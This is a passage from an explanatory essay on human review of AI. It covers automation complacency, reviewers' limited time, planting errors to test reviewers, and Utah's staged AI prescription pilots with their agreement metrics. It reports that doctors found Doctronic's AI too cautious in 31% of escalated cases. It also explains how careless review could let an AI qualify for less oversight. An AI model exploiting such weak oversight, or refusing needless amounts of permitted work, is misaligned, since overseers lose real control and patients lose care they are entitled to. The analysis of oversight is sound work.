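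A legal duty makes sense in many of these areas because a mistake mainly hurts someone other than the user, such as a job applicant whom the AI wrongly rejects. But most of the writing and coding tools in the experiments above probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 will not stop their makers from removing unpopular steps.

The duties are also easier to satisfy on paper than in practice. A "Refuse" button lets a reviewer intervene, but the reviewer also has to notice that something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically comply at each decision.

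### Does required review become a formality?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight that policies assign to them. He thinks requiring it anyway creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the employee who signs off on its decisions, and avoid responsibility for the harm. On this view, a useless review is worse than none, because it makes people accept a system they would otherwise question.

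Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at it. Users have to do their own work while also approving the agent's actions, judging its results and anticipating harm, and the agent produces information faster than anyone can read it. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose track of what the agent is doing and may lose the skills they need to correct it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly pointed out that automation leaves human operators least prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in.

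The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for lasting loss of skill. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for longer-term effects on users of AI agents comes mostly from users' own reports, early studies of other AI tools, and research on older automation.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in a long plan while the plan is running. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Some adaptation may already be happening. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, though nobody has shown that these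 interruptions come in time.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations help only people who are alert enough to read them. A better interface cannot make up for a reviewer who is tired from a long shift or does not understand the work.

The remaining objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training AI on users' preferences won't solve the problem if tired users prefer whatever is easiest to approve.

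A more modest version of this objection, that AI only has to review better than a person does, is harder to answer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks mainly for things that require no judgment. If automated checks have anywhere near as large an advantage in ordinary work, it would be safer to automate most routine approvals and save people's attention for the few decisions where they have information the AI lacks.

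### Checking the reviewers

An organization that requires review can plant errors to test whether the review works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses these errors could take a break, move to other work or get more training.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate accurately takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Planting many errors at once would make the figure more precise but could also make it misleading, because people probably look harder when errors are common. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The organization needs to spread the test over weeks, vary the errors, and make sure that none of them reaches a customer or patient.

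Reviewers also need enough time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically spent 33 seconds on each of the fuller prompts. At that pace, someone could review about 110 requests an hour. An employer who expects 200 leaves 18 seconds for each, which is closer to asking people to approve requests without reviewing them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful reading.

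They also recommend that the reviewer not benefit when the AI's work gets approved. Otherwise, even a reviewer with plenty of time has a reason not to find problems.

### Loosening review in stages

Utah is trying a third approach, in which doctors review all of an AI's prescriptions at first and fewer as it proves reliable. The state's Office of AI Policy can temporarily waive regulations so companies can test AI under supervision.

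Nolla Health's Utah pilot uses an AI that can write new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) describes the pilot's stages. Two earlier pilots, by Doctronic and Legion, cover only prescription renewals. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the plan for Doctronic, and the department also gives the requirements for Legion.

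| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before the prescription goes out | Every renewal in the first phase | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
| Doctors review soon afterwards | Second phase | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | Third phase | Every month | 10% every month, plus every escalation or side effect |
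| Requirement for moving on | Consistent safety | Over 98% agreement with doctors, then over 99% | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and state approval |

Staged loosening differs from the way users of coding agents abandon approval prompts because the state and the company set the conditions in advance, and the decision depends on results rather than on how tired or confident the reviewer feels. The state can also change or cancel a pilot.

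Doctronic's early results suggest that its doctors did not simply approve everything. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases.

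Of 100 typical requests, the AI would recommend renewing 72, and a doctor would question six or seven of those. A second doctor reviewed the questioned cases and usually sided with the AI, which would leave about two in dispute. But this second review could only improve the AI's score, because it excluded the renewals the first doctor had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, which wants to move to the next phase. The state has since begun an independent review.

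An AI could meet the agreement requirement because doctors weren't reviewing its prescriptions carefully. A doctor who approved every prescription without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time, so the less carefully doctors read, the sooner the AI would qualify for less review. Having two doctors judge each case independently, as Nolla does, helps only if at least one of them reads it. Planting a few prescriptions that any careful doctor would refuse, and stopping them before they reached a patient, would test whether doctors were reviewing carefully.

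The early stages also include too few patients to rule out rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing no such reactions among 500 patients.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Green warns about this kind of reassurance, although Doctronic's figures suggest that the review had some substance. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous as the stages progress.

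Keeping full review has drawbacks too. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medication. He has a commercial interest in that figure. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no robust evidence of benefits yet. The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

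The last stage depends on which mistakes a doctor can catch by reading a sample. Suppose Nolla's AI writes 200 prescriptions a month, and two contain a mistake that causes no obvious side effect. A doctor who reads 20 of them has about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes that month. That may be good enough for acne, which Nolla describes as low risk, but it would be much harder to defend for a drug as risky as warfarin.
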